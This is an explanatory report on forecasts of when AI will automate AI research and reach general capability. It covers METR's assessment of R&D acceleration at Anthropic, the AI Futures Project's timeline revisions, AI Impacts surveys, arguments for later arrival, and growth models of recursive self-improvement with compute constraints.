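They could also check *AI 2027*'s own predictions against events. In April they judged that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August at 70–90%. At 75% of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. In an exchange on Second Thoughts, a critic pointed out that the 65% came mostly from benchmark scores and data center construction, while uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level. A reply from the *AI 2027* side stressed that AI company revenue had since exceeded the scenario's predictions. Uplift matters most here because the scenario's acceleration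 depends on it.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Until the autumn of 2026, outsiders had to infer this speed-up from surveys and released models. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff worked at Anthropic, where they had access to internal benchmark scores, training data, and records of computing power and staffing, and could interview about 15 employees. They published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

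The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The result includes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 that excluded its newest internal models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

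METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It attributes perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI, also with substantial uncertainty. Most of AI's contribution comes from assisting researchers rather than working autonomously, although METR saw signs that autonomous work will soon matter more. It found no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study and it is not confident in that finding.

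METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted. Readers mostly have to trust METR on this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR takes no payment from Anthropic but depends on the company's permission to do such work, which Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) raises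 as a concern.

The published numbers have weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI may be improving faster than elsewhere. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate Anthropic's speed-up, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

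In informal Slack polls, employees using the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them 12 times as productive. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

Faster progress also has a plausible cause that has little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new technique can speed up progress for a while without AI speeding up its own development. METR acknowledges that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and attributes the speedup mostly to AI only in the later months.

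The study covers only Anthropic, and nobody has published a comparable one for OpenAI or Google. The doubling is still hard to dismiss as a product of the public benchmarks, because METR had access to far more than the published scores and believed the stronger evidence was in what it could not publish.

### From twice the pace to a forecast of 2027

Five days later the forecasters revised their dates again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. METR's figures give similar results. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the gain is 0.9, and AI's 80% share of that is 0.72, which gives a factor of 1.72. METR's rounder figure of 2 gives 1.8. If AI and the other causes multiply each other's effects, AI's factor is 1.9 to the power 0.8, or 1.67.

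Only three months earlier, the project's model had made this look very unlikely. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets, it gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026.

The forecast was lower because making employees faster does not speed up progress by the same factor. Suppose, for illustration, that coding takes 40% of a research project's time, and the rest goes to waiting for experiments and deciding what to try. Doubling the speed of coding cuts the total time from 100 days to 80, so research goes 1.25 times as fast. Coding 12 times as fast makes research only about 1.6 times as fast, and even instant coding would keep the figure below 1.7. A 1.7-fold speedup in overall progress probably means that AI is helping with more than coding, or that coding was holding research back more than the model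 assumed. The forecasters examined several explanations for their mistake and reached no firm conclusion.

Others also underestimated the speed-up, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz was surprised that they were surprised, because Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks before METR's study.

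The authors now all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. They also put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. They say METR's study influenced these changes more than any other single factor, and they used several methods to estimate the new date.

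| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the August model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

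The last method needs the most caution. Fewer than 400 of 10,000 simulated futures using Kokotajlo's inputs would pass the filter, and the forecast for 2027 comes entirely from them. In these futures, the settings happened to favor rapid automation. If the model underestimated the speed-up because part of it is wrong, the simulations that pass may match the present for the wrong reasons. Requiring them also to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 removes some of the fastest simulations and moves the forecast date later.

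The straight-line methods avoid this problem, and most of them still give 2027 without assuming that automation will speed up progress. But they are not independent, since several use the same benchmark index or the same company's reports. If METR's true factor were 1.3, the low end of its range, and AI caused 80% of the gain, the AI-driven speed-up would be only 1.24, close to what Greenblatt had predicted.

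Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the report as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is nearer than he had thought, and as moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating even without more computing power. Mowshowitz's forecast in *Quickly, There's No Time* is less confident than the AI 2027 project's. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if developers who made no effort to slow down had nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

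### Benchmarks and work inside the companies

The most serious challenge to a 2027 date comes from records of how well AI performs inside the companies that build it. OpenAI and Google have both published how often their models succeed on real internal tasks of different lengths. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates 80% horizons (the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time) of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he corrected for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The horizons that forecasters infer from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied, so the gap is widening.

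Part of that gap arises because METR measures the time a generally skilled programmer needs, while a specialist who knows the code can be up to ten times faster. Correcting for a tenfold difference would still leave a gap of a factor of three or four. Redwood Research estimated a gap of a factor of two or three, which did not seem to be growing quickly. This is much smaller than the uncorrected gap, but it concerns the 50% horizon. An 80% horizon falls sharply if a model fails a fifth of short tasks for mundane reasons, such as misunderstanding the request.

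Naam also doubts that AI deserves so much credit for Anthropic's speed-up. Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. But the analysis does not establish how much AI contributed.

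AI with short internal horizons can still speed up research a lot today, because a researcher who checks its work every 15 minutes can get much more done. METR found that most of the help at Anthropic takes this form. A superhuman AI researcher, however, has to work without anyone checking. Forecasting a date in 2027 from METR's measurement therefore requires assuming that AI that makes researchers faster will soon be able to replace them, and there is little sign of that in the internal records so far.

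## Expert surveys and the arguments for arrival decades from now

The AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Most AI researchers who answer surveys expect machines to match people at all kinds of work much later. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has the longest record of their views, with four surveys since 2016. In the latest, researchers collectively gave an even chance that by 2042 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date for an even chance was 2098.

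### Four rounds of one survey

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published in leading AI venues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the 2016 round, which went to authors at two machine learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2022 and 2023 rounds; the 2023 round added four more venues. AI Impacts collected responses for the fourth round in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. The fourth-round figures below come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

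| Round | Responses | Response rate | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 (1,580 analyzed) | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The survey's name for the milestone about tasks is high-level machine intelligence, and for the one about occupations, full automation of labor.

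These dates come from averaging all the respondents' forecasts, not from a typical respondent's answer. Each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, average everyone's probabilities for each year, and report the year in which the average reaches 50%. If one person gives machines a 90% chance of doing every task by 2047 and another gives them 10%, the average is 50%, although neither person thinks the chance is 50%.

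In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalyzed the 2023 survey answers, pooling the questions about tasks and occupations. On the median curve, the chance of full automation reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. Respondents disagreed widely, with a quarter putting the chance by 2048 below 1% and another quarter putting it above 60%. Adamczewski recommends quoting two points on the curve instead of a single median year. He also found that people cite the earlier date, for tasks, far more often than the later date, for occupations.

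The forecast date for AI that could do every task barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months to October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Over the same 14 months, the dates for 32 specific abilities, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average. Of the 18 abilities also in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in 2023 than in 2016. Perhaps ChatGPT persuaded researchers that one system could learn many skills, which would bring forward the date for doing every task without much changing the date for any single ability. The large shift could also mean few respondents had a firm view to begin with. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people.

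The falling response rate is less worrying than it looks, because larger mailings usually get lower response rates and Grace and colleagues found no sign in 2023 that people with unusual opinions were much more likely to answer. A more serious problem is that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and found that academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than those at frontier companies. Including more company researchers would therefore probably make the survey dates earlier. It is less clear that the dates would be more accurate, since company staff see unreleased models but also have money and careers that depend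 on fast progress.

A recent poll gives much earlier dates but is weak evidence. Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had contributed to papers on AI in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 22% thought AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. The poll defined AGI as only matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Still, 52% thought reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

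### Why tasks and occupations are decades apart

In the 2024 survey round, the forecast date for occupations was 56 years later than the date for tasks, though it should be no later. An occupation such as surgery consists of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation.

Slow adoption cannot explain the gap, because the instructions for both questions were to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore jobs, such as sitting on a jury, for which being human is an advantage in itself. Sarma and colleagues nonetheless describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

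Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they point to differences in what respondents saw before each question. People who answered about occupations had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just imagined a machine replacing a surgeon, and then doing a still harder job, may well give a later date than someone who reads the abstract phrase "every task". Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. AI Impacts also put the two questions to different random groups, so no respondent had to reconcile the conflicting answers.

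Answers also depend on whether the question asks for a year or a probability. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the year in which a given probability would be reached, and the other half for the probability by a given year. Adamczewski reports the median raw answers from 2023.

| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| In how many years will the chance be 50%? | 20 years | 70 years |
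| What is the chance within 20 years? | 30% | 2% |
| What is the chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations)? | 50% | 10% |

For tasks, respondents asked to name a year put the 50% chance 20 years away, while those asked to name a probability reached 50% only at 40 years. Because a change of wording doubled the estimate, the answers cannot be precise. They show that many researchers find very different dates plausible, and the survey gives almost no support for treating 2042 as more authoritative than 2098.

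### A panel with a demanding definition

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of experts in AI, economics and policy and compares them with superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what AI company leaders predict. The panelists also disagree widely. About half of the variation in their forecasts comes from differences between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

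In spring 2026 the institute asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. It may cost no more than five times as much as the human labor. A system that replaced most programmers and accountants but could not match a leading trial lawyer would not qualify.

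In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100. If it does, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

Including the remaining 20% and treating the panel's medians as one person's forecast gives an overall chance of AGI of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 50% by the late 2050s and 60% by 2065. A majority of the panel might also not agree until some years after a qualifying system exists.

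Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict events and revise their answers, give dates about two decades earlier. In July 2026, its median forecasts were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The second question sets a fixed list of tests, including holding a long adversarial conversation and having a robot assemble a model car. A system could pass these tests without outperforming top professionals in every office job. Metaculus users also choose to take part, so they may be unusually interested in AI. Grace and colleagues report Metaculus medians of 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025, so the rapid shift toward earlier dates seems to have stopped by 2026.

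### Erdil's case: missing abilities and scarce experiments

Surveys seldom record the reasoning behind the dates experts give. Ege Erdil argued in detail for late arrival in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, an essay Epoch AI published in April 2025. At the time, he expected AI to automate all remote work around 2045.

He argues in part that AI lacks more abilities than people notice. Systems have mastered things people find hard, such as chess and competition mathematics, before things people find easy, such as picking up an unfamiliar object or learning a job over several months. Each time a system gains an ability that once seemed decisive, its users discover others it lacks. A forecaster who thinks only one or two obstacles remain, such as carrying out long tasks, is therefore probably undercounting.

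The number of missing abilities matters a great deal if AI needs all of them to replace a worker. Suppose each has an 80% chance of arriving within ten years, independently of the rest. The chance of having them all by then is 64% if there are two and 11% if there are ten. The best reply is that the abilities are not independent. Language models learned to translate, program and answer exam questions from much the same training, and if the remaining abilities also arrive together, getting ten would take no longer than getting two.

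Erdil expects each major advance to need much more computing power. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that month, he and Tamay Besiroglu argued that companies can afford only a few more increases as large as those that brought earlier advances. After that, training would take an implausible share of the world's money and electricity, and progress would slow.

His other main argument concerns AI research itself. AI that could do a researcher's thinking would still have to run experiments, and those need computing power. How much this limits progress depends on how well thinking can make up for missing experiments. Economists often describe such a trade-off with this formula:

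*R* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*R* is the speed of research, *L* is the amount of research labor, human or AI, and *C* is the computing power for experiments. All three start at 1. The parameter ρ (rho) sets how easily labor can replace computing power.

If ρ is very close to zero, a hundredfold increase in labor with the same computing power makes research about ten times as fast. If ρ is −1, the same increase makes research only 1.98 times as fast, and no amount of extra labor can more than double its speed. An explosion of progress from software alone could happen only in the first case. ρ is hard to measure because companies have usually added researchers and computing power at the same time.

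The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes similar obstacles. Researchers have to handle ambiguous goals, and it can take a long time to learn whether a new algorithm improved a model. In a pilot study that the report cites, specialists in forecasting AI gave a median 20% chance that, in the next few years, AI would make progress like that of 2018–2024 within two years, while superforecasters gave 8%.

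The AI Futures Project's estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up at Anthropic does not settle the dispute, because it would follow from about three times as much research labor if ρ is near zero, or about six times as much if ρ is −1. Either increase seems possible, given that employees report very large personal gains that nobody can verify. A measured speed-up well above 2 with little extra computing power would be much harder to reconcile with Erdil's view.

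Erdil expects AI to transform the economy eventually, with explosive growth once it can do most kinds of work. In 2025 he co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. That July he and his co-founders wrote that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, had not yet had its "GPT-3 moment". They thought models would become much more general only after companies built far more training environments to teach them the abilities they lacked.

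### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the main delay will come after the technology is invented. In *AI as Normal Technology*, also published in April 2025, they argued that AI's effects on the economy will take decades even if its capabilities improve quickly. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they are not predicting that AI will be unimportant.

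They separate progress in AI methods from the building of useful products, the first use of those products, and their spread through the economy. Each stage has its own pace. A better language model may take months to train, but before using it, a hospital must connect it to patient records, test it on its own patients, settle who is liable for mistakes and retrain its staff. Reorganizing the work is often the slowest step, as it was when factories converted to electricity.

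Where errors are dangerous, caution slows adoption further, often with good reason. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool from the health software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospital use. They make a related point about benchmarks, that passing the bar exam shows a model can answer exam questions, which is not what lawyers do day to day.

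They also distinguish between how many people use AI and how much they use it. In a 2024 survey they cite, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

Greater capability would remove some of these delays. A system that could learn a hospital's procedures the way a new employee does would need less special integration. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that some knowledge comes only from acting in the world, however capable the system is. Drug developers must wait to see what happens to patients, and a company often has to try a new way of working to learn whether it succeeds.

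Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much weaker against a forecast about AI research. A company that automates its own programming needs no outside customers or licenses, and its staff already know how to use the models. A superhuman AI researcher could therefore exist before most hospitals and law firms had changed much. Narayanan and Kapoor would have to show that such a system is far off, or that it could not quickly produce systems that overcome the remaining delays.

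In November 2025 they addressed this in a joint essay with members of the AI Futures Project in the magazine *Asterisk*. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built strong AGI, and that strong AGI deployed in the near future would not be a normal technology. They also agreed that models would soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks but might still fail at mundane tasks. They still disagree mainly about whether companies can build strong AGI soon, and evidence of slow adoption in hospitals has little bearing on that question.

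Economists' forecasts allow for substantial effects sooner than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) reports that surveyed experts expected significant advances in AI by 2030. In the fastest scenarios, American growth could reach rates last seen around the Second World War, and a smaller share of people would be in the workforce. That would be a historic change, but the economy would still grow far more slowly than if it doubled every year or two.

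### Forecasts against the record

In October 2026, Todd compared these groups' near-term forecasts with about 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the pace of progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

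| Subject | Who forecast it | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
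| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd forecast the two benchmarks as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. His forecasts were higher than most, so the typical forecaster missed by more. He had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he has an interest in the result, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. But he reports his own mistakes, and most of these results are easy to check.

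"Almost everyone" is too strong, because Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts in another set were close on most benchmarks. Forecasters expected the best FrontierMath score to rise to 40% during 2025, and it reached 40.7%. Their clear miss was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where they were 20 percentage points too low. An earlier analysis of a Metaculus tournament, published by Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

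Some of the panel's newer forecasts already look slow. In spring 2026 its experts expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2030. Claude Mythos Preview could already complete tasks of about four hours with the same reliability, so the experts were allowing more than three years for one doubling, when recent doublings had taken about four months.

### What the misses imply for 2050

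Most of the forecasts that have come due covered only a year or two, but one of the misses was for a date decades away. In the December 2024 survey, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. The institute's panel expected this sooner but gave only a 60% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to do so by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. If the proof holds, the solution came less than two years after the surveyed researchers placed it about three decades away.

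Mathematics may be a special case, because a model can practice on problems whose answers a computer can check. The 2054 date was also hard to defend when researchers gave it, since it came 12 years after their date for machines that do every task better than people, which would include solving mathematics problems. The miss is a good reason to give the survey's other distant dates less weight. It does not justify replacing them with earlier ones, because the researchers may not have guessed too late about surgeons or lawyers.

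The benchmark misses are also less independent than they look in a table. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd explains that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and new trends. That one mistake would lead a forecaster to underestimate progress in mathematics, programming and time horizons.

How far a forecaster should move a date such as 2050 after underestimating benchmark progress depends on how much of the remaining work benchmarks measure. From 2026, the wait until 2050 is 24 years. If all progress toward AGI is twice as fast as expected, the date becomes 2038. But if only a quarter of the remaining work resembles what benchmarks measure, and the rest consists of abilities that nobody tests well, doubling the pace of that quarter saves three years, and the date becomes 2047. Erdil in effect argues that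 the untested part is large, and high benchmark scores alone cannot refute that. They do count against any forecaster who expected mathematics or programming to remain an obstacle for decades.

Company leaders' better record gives little reason to trust their long-run dates. Anyone who habitually predicts fast progress will score well during a fast period, and 18 months is too short to include a slow period.

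Economic data are even weaker evidence about who is right. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and none has appeared. This follows from Narayanan and Kapoor's account, but also from any forecast in which AI transforms research inside a few companies before it reaches the wider economy.

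## Where short and long forecasts differ in their assumptions

Forecasts for 2027 and forecasts for 2050 often predict different events, so part of the gap between them does not come from disagreement about how fast AI will improve. The table compares five of these forecasts.

| | Cotra, 2020 | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Erdil, 2025 | Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 |
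|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone and date | Transformative AI, median about 2050 | Superhuman AI researcher, probably in 2027 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply, even chance by 2042 | AI does all remote work, about 2045 | Large effects across the economy, after decades |
| Trend extrapolated | Price of computation, spending, algorithms | AI's research taste, uplift and automation inside companies | None, only respondents' judgment | Computing power behind past advances | Spread of earlier technologies such as electricity |
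| Effect of AI on research speed | Left out | 1.7-fold already, and rising | Up to each respondent | Small while experiments are scarce | Not central |
| Role of computing power | Decides the date | One input among several | Up to each respondent | Each advance needs far more of it | Not central |
| From benchmarks to real work | Not used, since brains are the yardstick | Gains carry over to research inside companies | Up to each respondent | Weak, because tests miss many abilities | Weak, because exams differ from daily work |
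| Speed of adoption | Not modeled | Immediate inside the company | Instructions exclude it | Fast once AI can do most work | Slow, and the main cause of delay |
| Policy | Nothing halts normal progress | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Science continues without major disruption | Not central | Caution continues where errors are dangerous |

Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about adoption while the AI Futures Project is right about research. Erdil and the AI Futures Project disagree more directly, about whether AI that does research will keep making research faster or whether harder problems and scarce computing power will offset the speedup.

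### When research speeds itself up

A machine able to design better machines would not necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the remaining ideas may get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. The mathematician I. J. Good had written in 1965 that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

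They build on a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling *A* halves the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. Let *R* be research effort. Leaving out a constant, the growth rate of *A* is

*g* = *R*^λ / *A*^β

Here λ sets how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If effort stays the same, growth slows as *A* rises. To keep *g* steady, effort has to grow fast enough to cancel the rising difficulty, so that λ times the growth rate of *R* equals β times *g*. The ratio λ/β, or *r*, is therefore the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort.

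Now suppose AI supplies the effort, and every 1% gain in efficiency raises research effort by φ%. Then *R* is proportional to *A*^φ, and the growth rate becomes

*g* = *A*^(λφ − β)

Growth speeds up only if the exponent is positive, which means that λφ must exceed β. Dividing by β gives the threshold:

*r* × φ > 1

The product *r* × φ is the strength of the feedback loop. The table shows its effect if β is 1, the first doubling of efficiency takes eight months (close to the recent pace), and the company adds no people or chips.

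| Strength of the loop | Each doubling compared with the last | Time to 32 times the efficiency | Time to about 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 7.5 years | 50 years |
| 1 | Same length | 3.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter | 1.9 years | 2.2 years |

AI does all the research in every row, but progress accelerates only in the last one. In that row, the formula gives infinite efficiency after 27 months, so some part of it must stop being true before then.

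The threshold matters more for what happens after a superhuman AI researcher arrives than for the arrival date, which straight-line trends alone can put in 2027. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by Davidson in which superintelligence arrives in about a year, but only if software progress can sustain its own acceleration.

### How strong the loop is now

In a rough estimate from September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues set *r* at 1 because algorithms had been getting about three times as efficient each year while research staff and chips also roughly tripled. They related efficiency to capability using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which tripling effective compute adds about seven points. This implies that each point must raise research effort by at least 15% for the loop to sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met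 this condition if switching models had made its research 15% more productive.

The available evidence suggests a smaller gain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, gave engineers no clearly measurable speed-up. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated a fourfold speed-up. This works out to about 9% per ECI point over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

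That conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of efficiency gains. They also list a 2026 estimate from Epoch AI that covers every stage of building a model and puts the gains at tenfold a year. Using it in the same calculation roughly doubles *r*.

| Rise in research effort over 16 ECI points | Loop strength if algorithms improve threefold a year | Loop strength if they improve tenfold a year |
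|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Twofold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Fourfold | 0.56 | 1.18 |

The loop is above the threshold only if both the engineers' estimate and the higher estimate of algorithmic progress are right. Even then, research effort may have recently grown by more than threefold a year, which would lower *r*.

The futurist and author Ramez Naam is more skeptical. In a September guest post, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. With threefold algorithmic progress, a shortfall that large would mean research effort rose only 1.3- to 1.6-fold over those 16 points. That is possible even if engineers write code four times as fast, because coding is only part of research. He also points out that OpenAI's models needed human help on 14% of research tasks that would take a person less than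 15 minutes. A chart from Anthropic showed Claude collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks but completing none autonomously.

Naam saw no sign in September that progress was accelerating, but two months later METR reported that Anthropic's pace had doubled, which weakens one of his arguments. Still, a faster pace doesn't necessarily sustain itself. Anthropic had also been adding staff and chips, and a single large rise in research effort speeds up progress for a while before harder problems slow it again.

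The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. This shows that ideas are getting harder to find, but the growth model already assumes this, even when the loop is above the threshold. Garicano and Imas's own model of the feedback bears more directly on the dispute, and it also makes an explosion look less likely.

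The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects models to improve at AI research as they did at mathematics, where they went from unreliable addition to solving a famous problem in about three years. He argues that in both fields a tireless system can find many easy gains that people have missed. Cunningham and colleagues cite some support for this. When Anthropic compared Claude models with human researchers on research decisions, Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But testing an idea about training can take far more computation than checking a proof.

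### Computing power as a brake

Experiments use most of the computing power that AI companies devote to research. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent only 10% of its research computing power on the final training runs of released models. If AI researchers become plentiful but the chips for their experiments do not, a loop that starts above the threshold can fall below it.

In the formula used earlier for Erdil's argument, ρ sets how easily labor can replace computing power. With that formula in the growth model, the strength of the loop is the product of three numbers: *r*; the percentage rise in AI labor for each 1% gain in software efficiency; and the percentage rise in research effort for each 1% of extra labor. Suppose these start at 1, 3 and ½, for a strength of 1.5. If ρ is negative, the third number falls below ½ as labor becomes plentiful, because experiments hold up more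 and more of the work.

| ρ | Strength at the start | With 10 times the labor | With 100 times the labor | Acceleration ends when labor reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Never |
| −0.2 | 1.5 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 32 times its starting level |
| −1 | 1.5 | 0.27 | 0.03 | Twice its starting level |

These figures hold the number of chips fixed, but the world's supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. With ρ at −1 and almost unlimited AI labor, automating research would cause a single jump in research effort, which would then grow at the same rate as the chip supply. With *r* at 1, software would after that jump improve about as fast as it has recently.

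Nobody has a good estimate of ρ. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to infer it in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of labor and computing power. The September paper, which they also coauthored, calls their findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments must grow with the models. If they must, the same chips allow fewer useful experiments each year.

How OpenAI uses its computing suggests that extra AI labor is still worth having. In July 2026 the company said that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. It would have little reason to shift computing to coding if its AI programmers were mostly waiting for experiments. But no company has published how it divides its research budget, and coding's share may still be small.

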